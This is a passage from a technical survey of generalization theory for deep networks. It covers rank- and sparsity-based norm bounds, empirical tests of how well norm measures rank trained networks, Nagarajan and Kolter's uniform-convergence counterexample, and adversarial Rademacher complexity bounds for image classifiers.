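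The best choice was p = 0 for every matrix in every model, so the experiment gives no information about intermediate values of p. Part of the reason is that each attention head works in 64 dimensions, so its matrices have rank at most 64 regardless of training. The feedforward matrices have no such limit, and their singular values fall more slowly. For them, the factors of depth and width that come with a positive p outweighed the reduction in the Schatten quantity.

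### Low rank in the features or in the weights

Weight decay is a reason to expect low rank in deep networks. Ledent and colleagues start from a theorem about networks without activations, which compute a single matrix A = W_L … W_1. Among all ways of writing A as a product of L matrices, the smallest sum of squared weights is L times the Schatten quantity of A at p = 2/L. Splitting each singular value σ of A evenly, so that every layer has σ^(1/L), reaches this minimum.

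With one layer, weight decay penalizes the singular values (0.5, 0.5) less than (1, 0), because their squares sum to 0.5 instead of 1. With ten layers, the exponent p is 0.2 and the sums are 1.74 and 1, so weight decay penalizes the matrix of lower rank less.

For networks with activations, most of the corresponding results are about the rank of the features (a layer's outputs on the data) rather than the weight matrices. Ledent and colleagues name this as a limitation of their theorem. Either kind of low rank can occur without the other. If a layer's weight matrix is the 1,000 × 1,000 identity and all its inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, the matrix has rank and stable rank 1,000, but on those inputs it acts like a matrix of rank 10. Conversely, a weight matrix of rank 2 followed by a ReLU can produce features that span all h dimensions.

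Li and Xu build their theory on the features. Their conditions concern the spectrum of the learned features, which they contrast with earlier approaches based on "pure weight-space compression". Let F be the matrix whose columns are a layer's inputs on the training examples. Changing the layer's weights by D changes its output before the activation by DF, so a change in D along directions missing from F has no effect on the training set. Up to constants, logarithms and some simplifying assumptions, their bound on the generalization gap for layers of width h is

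√(h × (k_1 + … + k_L) / n),

where k_i is the effective dimension of the inputs to layer i. It counts the directions in which those inputs are large enough to matter at a chosen precision, and weights each direction by a logarithm of its size.

Apart from the explicit depth factor, this is the rank bound at p = 0 with the dimension of the features in place of the rank of the weights. A rank-k matrix has roughly 2hk parameters, of which half specify k directions and half are the output weights on those directions. The proof of Li and Xu also has to account for both the directions and the weights, because the prior must be chosen without knowing which directions the features will occupy.

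Replacing each logarithm by its argument turns the sum over directions into the total squared length of the layer's inputs. Li and Xu attribute the large size of spectral-norm bounds to this step. The spectral norms of the layers below limit the total squared length, and if all layers have the same spectral norm, the result is the PAC-Bayes numerator without its logarithm.

Keeping the logarithms makes a large difference when the feature spectrum falls quickly. Suppose each eigenvalue of FFᵀ is half the previous one. Multiplying the product of the later layers' spectral norms by 1,000 then adds about 20 directions to the count but multiplies the PAC-Bayes numerator by a million.

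In the fully connected networks that Li and Xu trained on MNIST, the features entering the last seven weight matrices had effective ranks between 12 and 59 at a width of 4,096, and between 13 and 61 at a width of 64. Widening these layers 64-fold hardly changed the number of directions their features used. At the largest width, the features entering the first three weight matrices accounted for 3,761 of the total effective rank of 3,908, and the second of these layers used all of its 2,048 dimensions. The comparison does not include the ranks of the weight matrices, so it does not show directly that the features have lower rank than the weights.

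The evidence from residual networks on CIFAR-10 is weaker than it looks. The effective ranks summed over all layers fell from 23,432 in a 20-layer network to 6,925 in a 110-layer one. To save memory, however, Li and Xu first projected the features onto random subspaces with at most one eighth as many dimensions, which limited the ranks they could measure. In the 20-layer network, all five layers listed are exactly at this limit, for example 384 of 3,072, so their true ranks may be higher. The limit does not explain why most layers in the 110-layer network had an effective rank of zero. Their bound was still far from useful, since the complexity was about 2.6 million for 50,000 training images.

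Li and Xu's unconditional theorem uses the features on new data as well as on the training set, and nobody can observe the features on new data in full. Their measured values come from a version that uses only the training set. This version assumes, roughly, that new examples produce features in the same directions as the training examples, apart from components too small to matter. The assumption has to hold for every network in the class, and Li and Xu leave its proof as an open problem.

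Supporters of weight-based bounds have mostly accepted the point about features. Ledent and colleagues think a substantial change to their proof could cover low-rank activations, and Sakai and Imaizumi list low-dimensional activations among the structures their bound does not use. The nearest thing to a reply is a sentence in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* that describes Li and Xu's method as treating the remaining high-rank components as a negligible perturbation. For now, one can compute the weight-based bounds from the trained weights without an unproved condition, while the feature-based bound can be small even when the weight matrices have full rank.

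### Sparse connections

The same splitting argument works on individual weights instead of singular values. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* uses the sum of |w|^p over the entries w of each weight matrix. It counts the few large entries as parameters and uses the norm of the many small ones to cover them. As p approaches 0, the capacity term becomes √(L × N/n), where N is the number of nonzero weights in the network.

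Neither this bound nor the rank bound is always smaller. A 1,000 × 1,000 diagonal matrix has 1,000 nonzero weights but full rank, so the rank bound counts about a million parameters. A rank-one matrix of the same size with no zero entries has a million nonzero weights, but the rank bound counts only about 2,000 parameters.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, both bounds were well below the parameter-counting bound for convolutional networks with five fully connected layers of width 400 to 1,000. Training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces enough sparsity. Replacing products of spectral norms with measured activation lengths raised the best values of p. This fits the condition on small singular values, since a smaller magnification factor favors bounding small weights by their norm over counting them.

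## How the norm measures behave in networks trained without attacks

A norm bound can fail by being too large to guarantee anything, by ranking networks in the wrong order, or by growing with the training set while the test error falls. The calculations above already show the first failure, with capacity terms in the hundreds or thousands. Experiments on trained networks explain much of this excess and also test for the other two failures.

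### Trained layers damp random noise

The product P of the spectral norms describes the worst case, in which every layer magnifies an error as much as it can. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) tested how errors spread through VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, with a length equal to 10% of the input's length, and followed the error through the layers above. Relative to the length of the signal, the error shrank rapidly from layer to layer.

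A single matrix shows how this can happen. Let W be an h × h matrix with input x, and add random noise whose length is a fraction ν of the length of x. Because the noise spreads evenly over all h directions, on average

squared relative error after W = ν² × S/h, where S = ‖W‖_F²‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖².

Arora and colleagues call S the noise sensitivity. Sanyal and colleagues use it to argue for controlling the stable rank, which is the smallest value S can take. If S equals a stable rank of 4 and the width h is 1,000, a 10% error falls to about 0.6% in one layer. If x points in a random direction, S is about h and the relative error stays at 10%. The rapid damping in VGG-19 therefore suggests that the signals in a trained network lie along directions that the next layer stretches much more than average.

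Arora and colleagues also show exactly where the worst-case assumption hurts, by proving the PAC-Bayes bound again in a different way. From each weight matrix they delete every singular value smaller than δ times the largest, with

δ = γ/(3BLP).

The deletions change the outputs by at most γ in total. At most r_i/δ² singular values of layer i remain, where r_i is the layer's stable rank. Each takes about 2h parameters, so the total is 18 × L²hB²Φ/γ², which is the PAC-Bayes numerator apart from the constant and a logarithm. But for ten layers with spectral norm 2 and γ = B, δ is about 1/30,000, so the method can delete almost nothing. If the layers did not magnify errors, δ would be 1/30.

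Arora and colleagues' improved bound replaces the spectral norms with measured sensitivities and compresses each layer at random, so that the compression error resembles Gaussian noise, which the later layers damp. For VGG networks this reduces the bound by orders of magnitude. The guarantee applies only to the compressed network, because they checked the damping only on the training inputs. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the original network. The damping applies only to random noise, and an adversary can choose a direction that the layers magnify.

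### Ranking 2,187 networks

A bound far above 1 could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, since a constant factor does not change the ranking. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, so nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly. Repeated runs and a second dataset, the SVHN photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

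Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the same order as the generalization gap, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. A score of 0 is chance level. The score can be misleading, because a measure that tracked only depth and otherwise guessed would get 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure then gets 0.11.

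The table shows CIFAR-10 results for several measures. P is the product of the spectral norms and M is the product of the Frobenius norms. The last row is a measure of sharpness, which is how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, can spoil the training accuracy.

| Measure | Depth | Dropout | Learning rate | Weight decay | All pairs | Average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
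| Number of parameters | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| P | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.14 | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Φ/γ² | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| L × P^(2/L) | 0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.14 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| M | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.73 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| L × M^(2/L) | 0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Sum of stable ranks | −0.90 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
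| Sharpness | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The PAC-Bayes quantity Φ/γ² ranked about 77% of all pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation was negative for each of the seven settings. Jiang and colleagues call this the most surprising observation in their study of norms.

Much of the failure comes from depth. Deeper networks generalized better in these experiments, but P and M are products over layers and grew with depth, so they did as badly here as a count of parameters. Replacing M with L × M^(2/L), the smallest sum of squared weights for a given M, leaves the ranking of networks of equal depth unchanged but turns the correlation for depth from −0.91 to 0.91. The Frobenius norms therefore carried useful information about depth that multiplying them hid.

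Even among networks of equal depth, P, the product of squared spectral norms, was larger for the networks that generalized better. The sum of the stable ranks mostly correlated with generalization in the right direction among these networks, so P outweighed the more informative factor in Φ.

More dropout usually reduced the generalization gap but increased the weight norms. Using the initial weights as the reference matrix did not improve the spectral bound's average score, which was −0.51, compared with −0.43 for a zero reference.

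### What margins and reversed rankings can still tell

Dividing by the margin hardly mattered in this study, changing the average score of P from −0.48 to −0.46 and that of M from 0.12 to 0.13. The stopping rule is a likely reason. With ten classes, an example with a cross-entropy of 0.01 has a margin between 4.6 and 6.8, so networks stopped at that loss cannot differ much in their typical margins. In the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, by contrast, normalized margins distinguished networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, but raw margins did not. Normalization matters most when the networks differ in how much training has increased the size of their outputs or in how hard their data are to fit.

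Jiang and colleagues computed how much information each measure gives about which of two networks has the larger generalization gap, once two of the settings are known. This test ignores the direction of the relationship, so a strong negative correlation also counts as information, and spectral measures scored higher than the other norm measures selected for comparison. But a negative correlation does not support the theory, which requires a larger norm to go with a larger gap.

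Sharpness did much better than any norm. PAC-Bayes measures combine sharpness with the norm of the weights, but removing the norm barely changed the average score, which went from 0.36 to 0.35 for random perturbations and from 0.40 to 0.41 for worst-case ones. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) argues that such scores depend on the formula that merges the two quantities into one number. It treats sharpness and complexity as separate coordinates and tries a wide range of definitions for each.

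### Worst cases behind the averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) scored each measure by its worst case, because an average can hide a setting in which the measure always fails. They trained 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ten random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size. They compared pairs of combinations that differ in one setting and discarded the pairs whose difference in test error was within the noise.

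Each of the 24 measures had at least one such pair for which it predicted the wrong direction on every seed. The spectral measures were also poor on average, as in the earlier study. Predictions about width were hard to test because only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width showed a difference in test error larger than the noise. All the networks had far more parameters than they needed, and widening them further changed little.

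Norm-based measures did better than the others at predicting the effect of the learning rate. Many of the 24 measures also predicted the size of the generalization gap better than a constant guess did, although the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures based on sharpness did best. Dziugaite and colleagues used no dropout or weight decay, so the two studies cover different populations of networks, and a score from one does not carry over directly to the other.

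The path norm sums, over all routes from an input to an output, the product of the squared weights along the route. It stays the same when a hidden unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive factor and its outgoing weights are divided by that factor. The products of spectral or Frobenius norms can change under this rescaling, which is a defect of those measures. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the path norm was positively correlated with the generalization gap for every setting, with an average score of 0.31.

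Even the path norm is unstable in newer experiments. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With small training sets, the path norm was around 10^5 under stochastic gradient descent with momentum. It was near 0.1 under the Adam optimizer with the same learning rate, and between 10^5 and 10^6 when they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth. The test error barely changed. Cutting the learning rate also reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as they corrupted more of the labels.

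Their criticism extends to any measure that depends on the size of the weights. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations to a standard spread, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant leaves the function unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same predictor at every step as training with a matched schedule in which the learning rate grows exponentially. The weights can then be orders of magnitude larger with the same test error. To avoid this problem, Jiang and colleagues folded the normalization factors into the weights before measuring them, but the norm bounds do not include this step.

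Evidence in favor of the norm measures comes from single training runs. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) trained several architectures on random subsets of several datasets and plotted the test error against Bartlett and colleagues' covering complexity R as it grew during training. Once each curve was rescaled by its lowest point, the curves for large training sets fell onto one another. R therefore tracks the progress of learning closely within one architecture and dataset. The rescaling uses the best test error and the value of R at which it occurs, so the result cannot be used to predict a new network's error from R. It also does not cover comparisons across architectures, where the large studies found the failures. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) concludes from the earlier studies that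 norms alone do not explain how large networks generalize.

### Norms that grow with the training set

The bounds divide the capacity by √n, so growth in the norms can offset the benefit of more data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the norms do grow with n. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule fixes γ, so apart from n, only the weights can change the bound.

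The product of spectral norms grew in proportion to the number of training examples n, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds, with distances measured from the initial weights, grew as n^0.68, while the test error fell as n^−0.43. With 16 times as much data, the bounds become about 6.6 times larger and the test error falls to about 30% of its original value.

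The size of the effect depends on how training proceeds, as other runs showed:

| Setting | Growth of the bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^−0.43 |
| Same networks, γ set to the median margin | n^0.48 | n^−0.43 |
| Batch size 32 | n^−0.23 | n^−0.44 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.07 | n^−0.35 |

Using the median margin makes the training term in the bound 0.5, so the bound is at least 0.5, and it still grows with n. Training with cross-entropy keeps making the weights larger, but this does not fully explain the growth, because the product of spectral norms also grew as about n^0.3 with the squared loss, which has a minimum at finite weights. Bounds that use Frobenius norms measured from zero have the same problem. In a network of width 256, the total Frobenius norm grew as n^0.42 beyond about 8,000 examples.

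Small batches raise the bounds even though they slightly reduce test error. With 16,384 examples, going from large to small batches raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the increase to noise in the updates, which changes the weights in ways that do not affect predictions on new data.

The norm measures can grow with the training set, but they do not always do so. In the experiments of Dziugaite and colleagues, most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. The exceptions included the product of Frobenius norms, which rose in some cases, mostly for shallow and narrow networks. Zhang and Louis use linear regression to offer a possible reason why results differ. Suppose training picks the weight vector with the smallest ℓ_p norm among those that fit the data, for p between 1 and 2. The ℓ_r norm of that vector then keeps growing with the training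 set size n if r is below 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is above it. The ℓ_1.5 norm therefore grows when p = 2 and levels off when p = 1.5. Whether a norm grows depends on both the norm and the solution the optimizer selects.

### An example where every uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to the method of proof. The bounds in the preceding sections all rely on some form of uniform convergence, which means that the training and test errors are close for every classifier in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows that this method can fail even when the class is restricted to the classifiers that training actually produces.

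In its simplest version, each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 2y/√n for a label y of 1 or −1, and D noise coordinates. The noise is Gaussian with a squared length of about 32, and D is much larger than n. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds y times the input for each example. The learned weight on the signal coordinate is 2√n, so the signal contributes 4 to the margin of any example. The noise weights are the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

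On a new example, the noise weights are nearly unrelated to the input. With D = 1,000n, their contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, so the signal almost always determines the prediction and the test error is tiny. On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise vector, which raises the margin by about 32, to 36.

If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the classifier's margin on each example becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so it misclassifies all of them. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction δ of all possible datasets, and the original and the flipped dataset each fall into that fraction with probability δ. For δ up to 1/4, the bound must therefore still cover some dataset that produces a good classifier, along with its flipped version.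 The gap between that classifier's training error on the flipped dataset and its test error is almost 1, so even the best possible uniform bound is almost 1.

In the norm bound for linear classifiers, the capacity term is 2aB/(γ√n). The weight vector has length 6√n, which cancels the √n in the denominator. With inputs of length about 5.7 and γ = 36, the term is therefore about 1.9 for any number of examples.

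Nagarajan and Kolter reproduced the effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to separate two classes that lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. Moving every training point to the other sphere and switching its label produced a dataset that was equally likely to be drawn, and the network misclassified every point in it.

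The theorem covers only two-sided bounds, and the flipped dataset is a harmless case because the classifier does better on new data than on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proof techniques bound the gap in both directions, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. They also state that the theorem does not rule out useful bounds when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

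### Applying uniform convergence to a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the examples but argue that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. Their idea is to compare the trained classifier f with a substitute Q that depends less on the training data:

gap of f = (test error of Q − training error of Q) + (test error of f − test error of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of f).

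Only the gap of Q needs a uniform bound. A systematic way to build Q is to redraw part of the training data at random, train again and average over the results. On average, Q then has the same test error as f, so the middle term vanishes. However, Q may make mistakes on the original training set.

One example uses inputs made of d random bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are 1. An artificial learner gives the correct label everywhere except on inputs that are the exact bitwise opposite of a training example. Its test error is at most n/2^d, but for nearly every training set it misclassifies the dataset made of the opposites, so uniform convergence fails as before. Let Q be the classifier obtained by redrawing the first k bits of every training input. Q's error on the original opposites is roughly 2^(−k), and k only has to be somewhat larger than log₂ n for a uniform bound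 on Q to work. With 3,072 bits and 50,000 examples, redrawing 30 bits bounds the average generalization gap of the original classifier by about 0.4 percentage points.

The paper's other example is linear regression with more parameters than examples and noisy labels. Q is the predictor obtained by fitting the same model to the labels without noise, and it has a small uniform bound under suitable conditions on the inputs. The rest of f's error comes from fitting the label noise and needs a separate argument.

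The reply makes the technique work in these examples, but it does not fix the norm bounds, which apply directly to the trained weights and grow with them. Using the technique for a deep network would require finding a substitute with smaller norms and showing that its test error is close to the network's. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained networks combine a simple decision boundary with small irregularities around the training data. On this view, the strong bounds for compressed or noisy networks work because compression and noise remove the irregularities.

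## Adversarial Rademacher complexity, from linear classifiers to deep networks

The generalization gap becomes much larger when an adversary can alter the inputs. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which an adversarially trained residual network reached about 96% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on attacked test images.

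To study this gap, they use the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case loss, known as the adversarial Rademacher complexity. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every network in the class satisfies

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + 2 × adversarial Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof is the same as without an attack, because the worst-case loss is still a function of the original example. The hard part is bounding the complexity.

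### The cost of an attack on a linear classifier

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and the classifier computes a single score w·x, so the margin is y(w·x). An ℓ∞ attack may change each coordinate of x by up to ε. To lower the margin as much as possible, the adversary moves every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction. Moving coordinate j lowers the margin by ε|w_j|, so the worst margin is exactly

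y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. For w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the attack costs 0.7. An attack that moves x by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1 costs ε times the Euclidean length of w, which is 0.5.

The loss of margin is the same for every input, which makes the adversarial complexity easy to compute. Let the class contain all w of Euclidean length at most a. Write s_i for the random signs, S for their sum, and u for the vector Σ s_i y_i x_i. The agreement between the signs and the worst margins is

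w·u − εS‖w‖₁.

In the best w, each weight has the same sign as the matching coordinate of u, so coordinate j contributes |w_j| × (|u_j| − εS). If |u_j| − εS is negative, w_j is zero. The best agreement is therefore a times the length of the vector with entries max(|u_j| − εS, 0).

When S is positive, the attack only reduces the agreement. When S is negative, it raises each of the d entries by ε|S|, which adds at most ε|S|√d to the length. The average of |S| is at most √n, and by symmetry the draws with negative S account for half of it. This gives

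adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + ½ εa√(d/n).

The extra term is necessary. When S is negative, every entry is at least ε|S|, so the length is at least ε|S|√d. Averaging over the random signs shows that the adversarial complexity is at least about 0.35 × εa√(d/n). This complexity is also never smaller than the ordinary one, because reversing all the signs turns S into −S without changing any |u_j|, and the average of the lengths for S and −S is at least the length of u.

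Yin and colleagues proved bounds of this form, with a larger constant in the upper bound. They note that Khim and Loh independently proved a similar upper bound. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) quote a later theorem by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri with the constants derived here.

The factor √d appears because a vector of Euclidean length a can have an ℓ1 norm as large as a√d, which happens when all its entries have the same magnitude. If the class instead bounds the ℓ1 norm by a₁, the attack lowers a margin by at most εa₁, and the extra term is at most ½ εa₁/√n in any dimension. For a bound on the ℓp norm, the factor is d^(1−1/p), so the dependence on dimension disappears only when p = 1.

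### The dimension and the error rate

The lower bound concerns the complexity of the margins, which are unbounded. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and a different argument removes nearly all of the extra term from its bound. We can group the classifiers by ℓ1 norm so that ε‖w‖₁ varies by at most γ/10 within a group, which takes at most about 10εa√d/γ groups. Within a group, the attack lowers every margin by the same amount to within γ/10, so the ordinary margin bound applies with a slightly smaller γ. Splitting the allowed failure probability among the groups adds only a dependence on the logarithm of their number.

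For example, with a = 1, γ = 0.1 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images of 3,072 coordinates each, the extra complexity term adds about 7.8 percentage points to the bound at ε = 8/255, a common choice that allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The grouping argument uses about 174 groups, which add about 0.7 points.

This agrees with a result of Cullina and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. Yin and colleagues reply that Rademacher bounds are often tighter than VC bounds and that the Rademacher complexity of the losses governs uniform convergence. Their lower bound, however, is on the complexity before the bounded loss is applied. An attack can still make generalization harder by lowering the margins, which forces a smaller γ in the ordinary term aB/(γ√n).

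### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on attacked MNIST digits, with ten runs per setting. Each run used only 1,000 randomly chosen training images, to make the robust generalization gap visible. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights reduced this gap, and a stronger penalty reduced it further. They found the same effect in a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the full dataset. Their plots show the gap but not the test error, and a penalty can also shrink the gap by increasing the training error.

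They also tested the effect of dimension by changing the image resolution from 784 pixels to 196 or 3,136 while keeping each image's Euclidean length fixed. The gap grew with the dimension. However, the enlarged images replace each pixel of value v with four pixels of value v/2, so a linear classifier needs weights with twice the ℓ1 norm to produce the same score. The enlarged problem with radius ε is therefore equivalent to the original problem with radius 2ε. The experiment confirms that the ℓ1 norm determines the damage, but it does not separate the effect of dimension from that of a stronger attack.

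### A lower bound for deep networks

The linear result carries over to deep networks because, as Bartlett and colleagues showed, ReLU networks whose spectral norms have product at most P contain every linear function with a weight vector of length at most P/2. Yin and colleagues combined this with their linear theorem. For ℓ∞ attacks, the adversarial complexity of such networks is at least a constant times

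P × (‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n)),

where X is the matrix of training inputs. If all inputs have length B, then ‖X‖_F = B√n and the lower bound is of order P(B + ε√d)/√n.

Yin and colleagues contrast the factor √d with the ordinary covering bound, in which the dimension appears only inside a logarithm. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, however, ε√d is only about 1.7. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, an image has length 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, so the attack raises the lower bound by about 6%. That explains very little of a gap of 49 percentage points. The 6% figure would be the same at any resolution, because the length of an image also grows as √d. Ordinary bounds contain the same growth inside B.

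### Why the layer-by-layer proofs fail

For a linear classifier, the worst input has a simple formula, but in a deep network it depends on the weights of every layer. For example, a network might have a single hidden unit followed by an output weight of 1 or −1. On an example that should get a high score, the adversary lowers the hidden unit's value if the output weight is 1 and raises it if the weight is −1, so the first layer alone does not determine the attack.

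Peeling needs the same inputs at every round, and Xiao and colleagues (2026) show where this fails. After the last layer is removed, the expression still contains the worst-case inputs for the full network. The adversarial complexity of the shorter network uses that network's own worst-case inputs, which are generally different, so the recursion does not relate the two quantities.

The covering proof has a related problem. It treats the inputs Z that a layer receives from the training examples as fixed, but under attack Z depends on the layer's own matrix W and on the later layers. The proof also compares each network with a nearby one from a finite list, and under attack the two networks have different worst-case inputs.

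Several groups avoided these problems by replacing the worst-case loss with a surrogate that has no maximum over inputs. Khim and Loh moved the maximum through the layers with a tree transformation. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a surrogate based on an efficiently solvable relaxation. Their bound contains the term 2εb_1b_2/(γ√n), where b_1 bounds the sum of the absolute entries of W_1 and b_2 bounds the (2,1) norm of W_2. As in the linear case, an ℓ1 limit on the layer that receives the perturbed input removes the explicit dependence on dimension. Gao and Wang analysed the loss under a one-step attack, but Xiao and colleagues point out that their bound requires a lower limit on the size of the loss gradient and diverges as that limit approaches zero.

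Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input coordinates. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the cross-entropy loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian. For a linear classifier with one score, the Jacobian is w itself, so this sum is ‖w‖₁. Wu and Li train on the loss plus a multiple of this sum, so the theorem covers the same loss that they minimize in training. In their MNIST experiments, reducing the Jacobian norms improved both standard and robust generalization.

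If a surrogate loss is always at least as large as the worst-case loss, a generalization bound for the surrogate also bounds the robust test error. But this bound contains the surrogate's training loss, which can be much larger than the robust training loss, so it does not bound the robust generalization gap. A first-order approximation can be smaller than the worst-case loss, so a bound for it may not even bound the robust test error.

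### One input at which to compare two networks

The 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues, first circulated in 2022, works directly with the worst-case loss. Its main tool is an input at which one can compare two networks without a formula for the attack.

Take one training example and two networks, and let g_1 and g_2 be their losses as functions of the input. Let x_1 and x_2 be the worst allowed inputs for the two networks, so that their worst-case losses are g_1(x_1) and g_2(x_2). Then there is an allowed input x̄ for which

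|g_1(x_1) − g_2(x_2)| ≤ |g_1(x̄) − g_2(x̄)|.

Xiao and colleagues call x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. It is the worst input of whichever network has the larger worst-case loss. The proof has two cases:

- If g_1(x_1) ≥ g_2(x_2), let x̄ = x_1. Since x_2 is the worst input for the second network, g_2(x_2) ≥ g_2(x_1). Therefore 0 ≤ g_1(x_1) − g_2(x_2) ≤ g_1(x_1) − g_2(x_1).
- If g_1(x_1) < g_2(x_2), let x̄ = x_2 and exchange the roles of the two networks.

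The inequality depends on the choice of x̄. Suppose the two networks compute the scores x and −x, the loss is minus the score, and the adversary may move the input 1 by up to 0.5. The worst input for the first network is 0.5, with loss −0.5, and the worst for the second is 1.5, with loss 1.5, so the worst-case losses differ by 2. The inequality holds at x̄ = 1.5, where the two losses differ by 3, but fails at 0.5, where they differ by only 1.

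### A cover of the weights

The intermediate example still depends on both networks, so the usual covering argument, which requires fixed layer inputs, does not apply. Xiao and colleagues instead approximate the weight matrices themselves, and this approximation holds for all inputs at once.

Let M_j be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j, and let M be the product of these limits. Suppose the matrices of two networks in the class differ by at most δ_j in layer j, measured in the Frobenius norm. Replace the matrices of the first network with those of the second, one layer at a time, and consider an input of length at most B + ε. The layers below j stretch it by at most the product of their limits, the difference in layer j passes on at most δ_j times the result, and the layers above stretch that by at most the product of theirs. The total change in the output is therefore at most

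(B + ε) × M × (δ_1/M_1 + … + δ_L/M_L).

An h × h matrix is a point in a space of h² dimensions. To approximate every matrix with Frobenius norm at most M_j to within δ_j, a list of (3M_j/δ_j)^(h²) matrices is enough. The ramp loss changes by at most 2/γ times the change in the scores. Sharing an allowed error t in the loss equally among the layers then gives

ln(size of the list) = Lh² × ln( 6L(B + ε)M/(γt) ).

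The factor Lh² is the number of weights in the network. Xiao and colleagues put this expression into Dudley's integral and integrate over t up to a limit proportional to (B + ε)M/γ, the largest difference in loss that the norms allow. At that scale the norms cancel inside the logarithm, but they return as a factor in front. The result is

adversarial complexity ≤ 48 (B + ε) h √(L ln(3L)) × M / (γ√n).

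This form applies to attacks limited in Euclidean distance. For ℓ∞ attacks, the published theorem replaces B + ε with √d times the sum of ε and the largest pixel value, which is about 57 for CIFAR-10. Assuming an average Euclidean length of 28, no attacked image is longer than about 30, so using the actual lengths would roughly halve the bound. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version that limits the largest ℓ1 norm of any row in each matrix, which removes the √d, much as the ℓ1 limit does for linear classifiers.

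For the class with limits on the Frobenius norms, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least of order (B + ε)M/√n. The proof restricts the network to one active unit per layer with identity activations, which reduces the problem to linear classifiers. The bounds do not determine whether the factor h√(L ln L) is necessary under attack.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri had already bounded the worst-case loss of networks with one hidden layer, by analysing the optimal attack for such networks. In the form that Xiao and colleagues quote, with M_1 and M_2 as the limits on the two layers, their bound is of order

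(B + ε)√(hd) √(ln n) × M_1M_2 / √n.

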